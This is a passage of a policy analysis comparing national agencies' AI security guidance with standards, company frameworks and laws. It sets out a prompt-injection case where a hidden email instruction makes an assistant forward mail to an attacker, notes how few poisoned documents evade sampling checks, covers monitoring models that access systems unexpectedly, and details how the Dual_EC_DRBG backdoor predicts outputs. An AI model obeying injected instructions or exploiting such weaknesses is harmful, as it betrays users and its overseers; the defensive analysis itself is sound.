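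An auditor can verify these numbers, unlike the NSA's "within acceptable limits". But they measure how common bad material is, and a poisoning attack needs very little. Suppose a dataset of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A random sample of 4,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The automated check would probably include about 25, but it looks for forbidden words, which poisoned documents need not contain.

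### Is a forbidden answer a security failure?

The Chinese tests mainly check for content that the state prohibits. The TC260 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming national unity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A model can therefore fail a security test by truthfully answering a question about politics, even if nobody has attacked it.

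Translation slightly distorts the difference, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The same documents therefore cover hacking, harmful content and accidents. Version 2.0 of the framework also warns that people could lose control of AI. In this respect, it is closer to the October 2026 American practices on control incidents than the 2023 guidelines are.

ANSSI sets a much narrower scope. *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the cyber security of an AI system by analogy with that of other systems, to determine which weaknesses it covers. The 2024 guide leaves ethics, privacy, intellectual property and the quality of a model's answers to other bodies. It does recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but mainly to stop leaks and malicious requests. It also lists damage to an organisation's reputation among the possible effects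 of an attack on a public chatbot.

South Korea falls somewhere in between. Jung reports that the NIS's concerns in 2023 included realistic fake news as well as leaks of personal and work information. The agency is now working with Korea's AI safety institute to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Those tests also examine a model's answers, but they look for dangerous help rather than political opinions.

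The narrow definition is better for a security team, which can investigate a stolen password or a poisoned dataset without deciding what people may say. But if a ministry's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice without being attacked, ANSSI's guide recommends little beyond testing the quality of its answers before release, so someone outside the security team has to be responsible for such failures.

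### What co-signing the 2023 guidelines meant

France's ANSSI, Germany's BSI, South Korea's NIS and Singapore's CSA signed the 2023 guidelines. No Dutch or Chinese agency signed them, although a Dutch agency later signed the guidance on industrial equipment.

The four agencies thereby endorsed a common approach but took on no legal duty. The NCSC and its partners offer the text "as is" and accept no liability for its use except where the law requires it. The guidelines contain no deadline for adopting the advice domestically and no arrangement for the agencies to accept one another's security checks. Only the NCSC and CISA promised to keep the guidelines under review.

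ANSSI signed the 2023 text but later gave stricter advice. The text suggested a login and a confirmation before users send sensitive data to an outside AI service. Five months later, ANSSI told French organisations never to send sensitive data to a public AI service.

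## How does it compare with standards and industry frameworks?

Besides the agencies' handbooks, a company can use formal standards, lists of common attacks and the policies that AI companies write for themselves. These sources overlap considerably but serve different purposes. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) sets out four questions that security teams often use to build a threat model: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. Lists of attacks help with the second question and handbooks mainly with the third. Standards and auditors exist largely for the fourth, and the agencies have published little that helps answer it.

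### NIST's frameworks

The US standards institute NIST has four relevant projects and has finished only two of them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023, is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Security is one of the qualities it covers, along with fairness, privacy and reliability. Its advice falls under four functions: "govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which a system works and the people it could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers choosing which risks to act on. NIST is now revising the framework. In a plan of July 2025, the White House told the institute to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page also announces a version for critical infrastructure,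 which was a concept note in April 2026. The framework can help a board decide who is responsible for AI, but it gives engineers few specific settings to change.

The taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defines terms and classifies attacks by criteria such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the taxonomy's March 2025 edition as final. A common vocabulary is useful when teams compare test results. The BSI, for example, uses "evasion attack" unusually broadly, so two teams could mean different things by the term.

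*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, resisting attacks that use AI, and using AI for cyber defence. Seven of the nine named authors work for MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a catalogue of attacks on AI. The preliminary draft was published on 16 December 2025. NIST took written comments until the end of January, held a workshop that month and ran three online sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

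Control overlays should be the most practical of the four. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes least privilege as control AC-6. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST plans five, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In 2025, NIST aimed to release the first public draft early in the fiscal year starting that October. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The overlays for agents, which are probably the ones most companies are waiting for, did not yet have an outline.

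### Standards for organisations and their auditors

A joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC writes international standards on AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside certifier can check whether an organisation meets these requirements and issue a certificate.

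A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers and is meant to support their competence, consistency and reliability (ISO/IEC, 2025). A certifier may not advise the companies it certifies on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation board. The agencies' handbooks have no comparable rules because the agencies don't offer certificates.

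A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but it is little evidence of how well any particular model resists attack. If the aircraft parts maker assessed the risk to its fine-tuned weights, judged it small and documented the decision, an auditor might find nothing wrong with the management system even though the weights were stored on an ordinary server.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27090, deals with the attacks themselves. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultant's summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible effects, and how to detect and limit it. The standard offers guidance and contains no requirements that a certifier could test.

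ISO27001security complains that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely ignores accidents, design flaws and insiders. This gap is more noticeable because, two days after the standard came out, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices on control incidents, in which an AI system causes harm although nobody has attacked it.

### How British advice became a European standard

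The 2023 guidelines are the clearest example of agency guidance turning into a formal standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) built on them, with 13 principles for developers, operators and those who control data. The code is voluntary, but those who choose to follow it must meet the provisions marked "shall", while provisions marked "should" are recommendations.

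The government asked for views from anyone, in Britain or abroad, between May and August 2024. The science and technology ministry's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer such consultations are seldom typical of the companies that have to put the principles into practice.

The ministry always intended the code to become an international standard through ETSI, a European technical standards body. In April 2025, ETSI (2025) published a first version, which divides the 13 principles into 72 items that a company can track. A full European Standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Many of the European Standard's provisions match the British code word for word.

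ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more specific than the agencies' guidance on some points. For training data from public sources, it recommends recording at least the address of each page and the date and time of collection. The AI bill of materials that the agencies recommend might name only the web crawl. With ETSI's more detailed records, a developer who learns that a page was poisoned during a particular week can check whether the dataset includes a copy from that week.

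At first, the standard lacked a test for compliance. Sotiropoulos, a security architect whom the ministry hired to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, left out how to verify that a company meets each provision. The guide explains that this job belongs to standards bodies and certifiers. ETSI assigned it to a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to a government notice on Wired-Gov. The notice also said that the British code would soon change to match the new standard.

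AI systems need repeated testing because retraining or an update can change how they behave. ETSI (2026) therefore published a separate method in January for assessing them continuously and, where possible, automatically.

### Lists of attacks

OWASP, a nonprofit that relies on volunteers, is known for its lists of the ten most important risks in web applications. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models starts with prompt injection. In December 2025 it added a list for AI agents, which includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Programmers use these lists to remind themselves what to look for, and companies that test software often organise their reports around them.

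MITRE's ATLAS is larger and closer to an encyclopedia. It describes techniques that attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated, and arranges them by the attacker's purpose at each stage, from reconnaissance to final damage. It also has case studies and suggested defences. A security team can try a technique from ATLAS on its own system and see whether it sets off an alarm.

Cheah thinks a taxonomy isn't enough by itself, because a company also has to decide where to spend a limited budget. According to the same article, testers can give only statistical assurance about generative AI. A model that resists 1,000 malicious prompts may still follow the next one. This is a problem for anyone who wants a simple pass or fail, including people who write formal standards.

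### What the companies have written

Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023, five months before the agencies' first guidelines. Its six elements include extending a company's existing security to AI and automating its defences. In July 2024 Google and other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Coalition for Secure AI under the standards organisation OASIS. The coalition develops shared methods and tools for tasks such as securing software supply chains and designing secure agents, but it doesn't certify anyone.

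Frontier developers also have their own security tiers, which get stricter as models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links certain capabilities to levels on RAND's scale. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches a "High" capability level, for example in helping with biological weapons.

Anthropic put its third tier into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The tier was meant to stop most attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. About a week before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the insider threats the tier covered. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy to separate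 what it would do alone from what it thinks the industry should do.

There may have been good reasons for each change. But a company that writes its own standard, decides whether it has met it and can revise it days before a launch is less constrained than one that has to satisfy an outside assessor.

### Two controls in four kinds of document

All the documents recommend that developers protect model weights and that operators limit what an agent can do, but they differ greatly in how much they require.

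The agencies' 2024 sheet, which includes two-person access and an isolated vault, has the most demanding public guidance on protecting model weights apart from specialist work such as RAND's. The formal standard, from ETSI, has only one sentence on the subject, which requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. The requirement is so loose because it applies to everyone from a frontier laboratory to a shop with a chatbot. ETSI's reference list includes neither the 2024 sheet nor RAND's study, so developers who start from the standard won't find the more detailed advice through it.

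OWASP's list for language models has become less specific about stolen weights. "Model Theft" was the tenth item in 2023, but the 2025 edition no longer lists it separately and covers copying through queries under "unbounded consumption". Most readers of the list build applications on models hosted by someone else, so they don't hold weights that could be stolen. ATLAS still covers both extraction through queries and ordinary theft of files.

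The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners has the most detail on agents. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and that someone assess the risk. An assessor could check this, since the operator should be able to justify each permission.

OWASP calls the problem "excessive agency" and divides it into three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a plug-in that can also send messages. A hidden instruction in one email could make the assistant forward the user's mail to an attacker. OWASP suggests using a plug-in that can only read mail, using a login with read-only rights, or requiring the user to press "send". Any of these would stop the attack, and a programmer could set up the first two in an afternoon.

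Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) is even more exact. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it recommends that an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside world. The procurement agent from the Australian-led guidance reads what suppliers send, sees financial records and approves payments. It has all three properties, so under Meta's rule a person should supervise it.

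| Control | Document | How precise | Who can audit it | What counts as compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | NSA's 2024 sheet | High: names specific measures | The operator, or an auditor it hires | Not defined |
| Model weights | ETSI standard | Low: "proportionate" protections | An independent assessor | A judgement that the protections fit the risk |
| Model weights | OWASP's 2025 list | Low for stolen files, higher for copying through queries | Any security tester | Not defined |
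| Model weights | Anthropic's third tier (2025) | Medium: names the attackers and some of the measures | Anthropic, or an auditor it chooses | Anthropic's own finding that it meets the tier |
| Agent permissions | ASD’s ACSC guidance | High: dozens of measures | The operator, or an auditor it hires | Not defined |
| Agent permissions | ETSI standard | Medium: only what the function requires | An independent assessor | A reason and a risk assessment for the permissions |
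| Agent permissions | OWASP's 2025 list | High: three causes, with fixes | Any security tester | Not defined |
| Agent permissions | Meta's rule | High: a count of three properties | Anyone who can inspect the agent's design | At most two properties, or human supervision |

The most detailed documents don't define compliance, while the formal standard, which an outsider is supposed to assess companies against, leaves the most to judgement. A company could combine the two by citing the agencies' measures as evidence that its protections are "proportionate", and an assessor would probably find this persuasive. But the standard doesn't require the assessor to expect those measures from a company that has chosen weaker ones.

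### Who borrows from whom

The agencies rely heavily on other organisations' lists and frameworks. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell operators to use up-to-date taxonomies when modelling threats to AI agents, naming OWASP and ATLAS. In an appendix on what organisations should have in place before using agents, they also recommend OWASP's list for web applications, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks and NIST's framework for secure software development.

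The agencies' one reservation is that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This was already somewhat out of date in April 2026, because OWASP had published its list for agents four months earlier, and the agencies include that list in their further reading.

Standards also borrow from the agencies. The British code and the ETSI standard cite the 2023 guidelines, an Australian introduction to AI and German advice, as well as OWASP, ATLAS and frameworks from Google and OpenAI. The agentic guidance then lists the British code and the ETSI standard as further reading. This helps to keep the advice consistent, but it also means that five documents with the same recommendation aren't five independent opinions. Later documents could easily repeat a flaw in the original reasoning. The older advice on filtering out prompt injection may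 be an example. ASD's ACSC still recommends injection filters for agents, though it now warns that controls on input only "partially mitigate" many of the common risks.

### What agencies add and what they lack

The agencies' main advantage should be what they know about attackers. OWASP's volunteers can work out how somebody might copy a model, but they have no intelligence on which companies are doing it. The distillation advisory draws on such intelligence, but the general handbooks contain very little of it. A well-informed engineer could have written most of the 2024 sheet from public sources, and the agencies refer readers to ATLAS for descriptions of attacks.

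Agreement among allies is a more reliable benefit. A supplier that sells to several countries' armed forces can follow one text on agents instead of six. A security engineer may also find it easier to get money for a measure the NSA recommends than for one from a volunteer project. ISO and IEC sell their standards, but the handbooks are free, which matters to a company like the parts maker.

By contrast, the agencies provide no test of conformity. The parts maker can tell a customer that it follows the 2024 sheet, but it has no agreed way to prove this, and the customer has little basis for comparing two suppliers that make the same claim. Even the agencies' guidance on agentic AI refers to the "immaturity of relevant standards".

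The agencies also consult less openly than NIST. For the 2023 guidelines, they took contributions from selected companies and research bodies, then published the finished text. NIST developed its risk framework through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Small companies and critics could therefore object before the text was final.

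Developing a standard also takes a long time. The ISO/IEC standard on threats took about four years, and in that time language models went from a curiosity to a normal part of office software. The American practices on control incidents came out within months of the incidents that prompted them. An agency can warn about a new problem while a standards committee is still defining its terms, but to move that fast it has to skip some consultation.

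The agencies publish quickly, but speed is a weak excuse for their documents' shortcomings because they don't always revise them quickly. The 2023 guidelines went more than two years without an update. Standards bodies aren't always better, since NIST's risk framework is older and its revision is unfinished. The agencies can revise quickly when they choose to, as they did with the supply chain sheet after five months.

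### Advice from agencies that also attack

The most serious objection to taking advice from the NSA and its partners is that they break into computer systems as well as protect them. Once everybody fixes a weakness, an agency's own hackers can no longer use it. The agency therefore has a reason to give slightly worse advice than it could, and readers cannot easily tell whether it has.

This has almost certainly happened before, in a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so software needs a source of unpredictable numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four methods, including one called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret internal number s. Each step works like this:

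1. The generator multiplies P by s and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as the new s.
2. It multiplies Q by the new s, takes the horizontal coordinate of that result, removes 16 bits and outputs the rest.

Multiplying a point is easy, but working backwards from the result to the multiplier is practically impossible. An outsider who sees the output therefore shouldn't be able to find s. But suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. This person takes one output, tries the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

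d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the horizontal coordinate of sP is the generator's next internal number. From then on, the person can predict every output and work out the keys that the software makes from them.

At a conference in 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that a back door was possible, but not that anybody held the key to it. The standard did not explain where P and Q came from. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST told users to stop using the method and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had earlier accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

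The case also shows that such a weakness can help other attackers. Firewalls made by the network equipment company Juniper used the same method with a different Q, and in December 2015 the company found unauthorised code in them. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, presumably with one whose key the intruder knew, and could then decrypt customers' traffic.

Defenders of the agencies can point to the Data Encryption Standard, on which the NSA advised IBM in the 1970s. Outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness in its tables, whose design nobody would explain. Around 1990, academics published a powerful method of attack, and the tables turned out to be unusually resistant to it. The designers had known about the method and kept it secret. The NSA had strengthened the standard against this attack, but it had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key, which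 left the standard open to anyone with enough computing power. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

A better reply is that the AI handbooks offer few places to hide a deliberate weakness. The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG depended on unexplained numbers that almost nobody could check, whereas any competent engineer can see why an email assistant shouldn't be able to pay invoices. Bodies with no foreign intelligence role, such as OWASP and Germany's BSI, give much the same advice. The main exception is where the handbooks refer readers to cryptographic standards, for signatures or for storage devices. Outside cryptographers have examined these standards much more closely since 2013.

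Omission is a more realistic worry than sabotage. If the NSA knew of an unpublished flaw in the chips that run most large models, it could leave the flaw out of a handbook without writing anything false. The United States and Britain have each published the procedure officials use to decide whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for intelligence work. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws in its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Outsiders can't examine the individual decisions.

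## When does the guidance become an obligation?

A company can ignore all the guidance described so far without breaking the law. The recommended measures become mandatory only when an order, a contract, a statute or a court's standard of reasonable care requires them. The texts that impose such requirements mostly cite NIST's documents or describe similar measures directly, and hardly ever mention the agencies' AI guidance.

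### Orders to government systems

The NSA has its most direct authority over national security systems. A 1990 presidential directive made its director the national manager for their security, and a January 2022 memorandum let the director issue binding directives to the agencies that own those systems. If such a directive required two-person control of model weights, those agencies would have to comply. CISA has a similar power over civilian federal networks. Neither agency can use these powers to order an ordinary private company to do anything.

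Military AI also comes under the defence department's own rules. DoD (2025) describes its AI tailoring guide as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each part of the department choose the measures that suit its system. But every system in the department needs a formal authorisation, and its owner must select controls from a catalogue written for national security systems, even if the system isn't one.

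The servers and software around a model need an authorisation to operate. The model doesn't need its own, but the team has to assess it and add its source, training background and test results to the evidence for the whole system. An official then accepts the remaining risk or refuses. Nobody in the department may run the system without a valid authorisation, which is a real sanction. But the official has a lot of discretion and can even approve an unmonitored system if the justification is recorded.

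The DoD guide draws heavily on MITRE's ATLAS and lists several NIST publications as references. The only NSA publication on the list is a 2020 manual on erasing and destroying storage devices, which staff must follow when they dispose of an AI system. The list omits the NSA's sheets on deployment and data security, both available by then.

The guide came out in July 2025, five months before Congress passed the defence act for 2026. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems and asked for a report by 31 August 2026. The policy has to cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

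### Defence contracts

The next provision of the act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the secretary of defence to write a security framework for AI and then change the department's contract rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI that the department has acquired. The protected material includes model weights, source code, training data and training methods.

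The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It should focus on the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to what national security systems have. Much of this resembles the NSA's 2024 sheet, but the section names NIST's security publications as a source and doesn't mention the NSA. A separate provision, section 6601, requires the NSA to write guidance on theft but imposes no duty on companies.

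Congress added a condition, absent from the handbooks, that the secretary must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and tailor the rules to what each company does. A company that only stores a model should therefore have different duties from one that trains it.

Section 1513 has no deadline. According to *CMMC for AI?* by the law firm Crowell & Moring, it required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026. Contractors have no new duty until the department amends its rules, which can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

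The department also has to build the framework on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that it has partly suspended. CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. Many of them would have needed an assessment by an outside firm from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that requirement on 13 July, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October.

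An older contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, still requires contractors that hold certain defence information to follow a NIST standard, SP 800-171, and to report cyber incidents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the suspension affects how contractors demonstrate compliance, "not whether they must comply". A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. McGuireWoods (2026) also expects this enforcement to continue during the suspension.

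In one such case, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The company's consultant later put the score at −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its score for almost a year, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The case didn't involve AI, but the same clause would cover an AI system that holds the same information.

For the aircraft parts maker, this old clause matters more than the new law. If its archive contains protected defence information, the servers that run its document assistant already have to meet the NIST standard. Section 1513 would cover a crack-detection model that the company built for the department, but not the document assistant, because the company bought that for its own use.

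Contract rules can take effect quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued an AI contract policy that officials could use immediately, before the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A Senate bill of October 2026 would add further to the defence rules, combining new reporting requirements for large AI contractors with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

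### Statutes in Europe and the American states

Some laws bind AI companies whether or not they sell to a government.

| Law | Whom it binds | From | Main security duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring | Originally August 2026; the EU has moved to postpone this to December 2027 for most systems | Resist attacks, including poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors |
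| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | "Adequate" protection of the model and its physical infrastructure; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights; report critical incidents within 15 days |
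| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

Breaking either article of the EU act can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

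None of these laws requires companies to follow the agencies' handbooks. Article 15 names many of the same attacks as the 2023 guidelines, but a provider's easiest way to show compliance will be to follow official European standards. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. A third body, ETSI, wrote the standard that grew out of the 2023 guidelines, so a company that meets it won't automatically be presumed to comply with the act.

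California mostly lets developers choose their security measures. A developer has to explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses national and international standards, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

Under SB 53, federal guidance can gain legal force in one way. California's emergency services office may designate a federal "guidance document" on incident reporting whose standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses to report under that document then breaks state law if it doesn't meet the document's standards. The October 2026 practices on control incidents probably wouldn't qualify as they stand, because they let each company set its own thresholds and severity scores.

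### Promises to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted another set of duties by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

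The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

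The White House says the controls are supposed to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The October practices, which came out 17 days after the accord, cover a similar subject.

A company could meet the auditor deadline without much of an audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because a company could "hire an external auditor" by contracting with either an experienced certifier or a friendly consultancy.

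The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. A company that breaks it therefore mainly risks embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it deceived the public, since US consumer protection law covers false promises. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

The government can also put pressure on a company that won't cooperate. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing their release (Fortune, 2026). An executive order that month created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. After the export controls, a developer may not feel entirely free to decline. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model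 Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the scheme could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Any customer can make guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract. If the parts maker required its vendor to follow the NSA's 2024 sheet, the two could easily disagree about what "following" it means, because the sheet doesn't define compliance. The parts maker would do better to copy the measures it wants into the contract, such as signed model files and notice before any change of model. Defence contractors already pass duties down by contract. They must include the DFARS clause in subcontracts that involve protected information, so an aircraft manufacturer has to impose it on the parts maker, which may have to impose it on its own suppliers.

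Insurers can also give voluntary advice contractual force by asking about it on application forms. The handbooks recommend multifactor login but don't require it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multifactor login, but Travelers alleged that the company used it only for its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

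Guidance can also matter after an accident, when a court decides whether a company took reasonable care. A company can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judges thought the precaution was so obviously worthwhile that the owners should have taken it anyway.

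An agency's warning can help show that a company knew about a danger. In March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team, now part of CISA, warned of a serious flaw in a common piece of web software. The credit bureau Equifax failed to fix it on one system, and intruders stole data on about 147 million people. The Federal Trade Commission cited the warning in its complaint, and Equifax settled with regulators in 2019 for at least $575 million. The settlement did not include a negligence verdict, but a private claimant could also cite a warning as evidence of what a company knew.

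The Equifax warning named one flaw and one fix. An AI handbook that recommends "appropriate restrictions" would be much weaker evidence, because a company could argue that its restrictions were appropriate. The distillation advisory or the NSA's list of MCP flaws would be more useful to a claimant. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company some protection against data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The frameworks named in the law come from NIST, ISO and similar bodies, not from the NSA.

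### Should it stay voluntary?

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that the vice president praised this policy when the accord came out.

Speed is a good reason to keep guidance voluntary. An agency can respond to new incidents within months, while a new defence contract rule can take years. Guidance is also easier to correct. The agencies once advised developers to dilute poisoned data with clean data, and experiments later undermined that advice. If a regulation had required this, developers would have had to keep paying to do it until somebody amended the regulation.

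Supporters also argue that companies speak more candidly to an adviser than to a regulator. An engineer is more likely to tell CISA about a near-miss if the report can't lead to a fine. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fit the record especially well. Companies could already report voluntarily, and the public still learned of Anthropic's visa applications months late. A law that required reports but limited their use as evidence would deal with much of the problem.

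The main argument for binding rules is that a developer bears only part of the damage when its model weights are stolen. Suppose a developer could prevent a theft by spending $50 million a year. The theft would cost the company an expected $30 million a year in lost sales, but would do $500 million of damage to everyone else. The spending is worthwhile for the country, but the company would lose money on it and have $50 million less to spend on competing with a developer that didn't take the same precautions. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage, at least between companies in the same country.

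Binding rules burden firms unevenly. Under CMMC, an outside assessment takes a larger share of a small supplier's revenue than of a large one's. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses about the programme, and over half supported the suspension, many of them complaining about the burden on smaller businesses (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)). People with complaints are more likely to answer such a request. But the suspension hurt firms that had already paid for an assessment, because competitors that had waited could now bid without one.

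The arguments about speed and changing technology apply much more to some measures than to others. The best way to filter a prompt may change within a year, but least privilege and multifactor login are older than language models and will probably still be good practice in ten years. It would make sense to require a few stable measures, along with incident reports and outside checks, and to leave the rest to guidance. Section 1513 could produce something like this for defence contractors if the department keeps the requirements short.

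Secrecy weakens the case for voluntary rules. Fortune reported that when the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating new models, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can't point out mistakes in an unpublished framework or check whether companies follow it, and the same is true of classified guidance on model theft.

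### Who would write the rules?

CISA would be an obvious choice to write rules for civilian companies, since it already advises many of them. But when President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators, CISA was "nowhere to be seen" (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Four weeks later, it was still missing from public discussion of the group. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts feared the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

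CISA has also lost about a third of its staff under President Trump and scaled back its help to operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). By contrast, a report in August had recommended designating AI as critical infrastructure and making CISA the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

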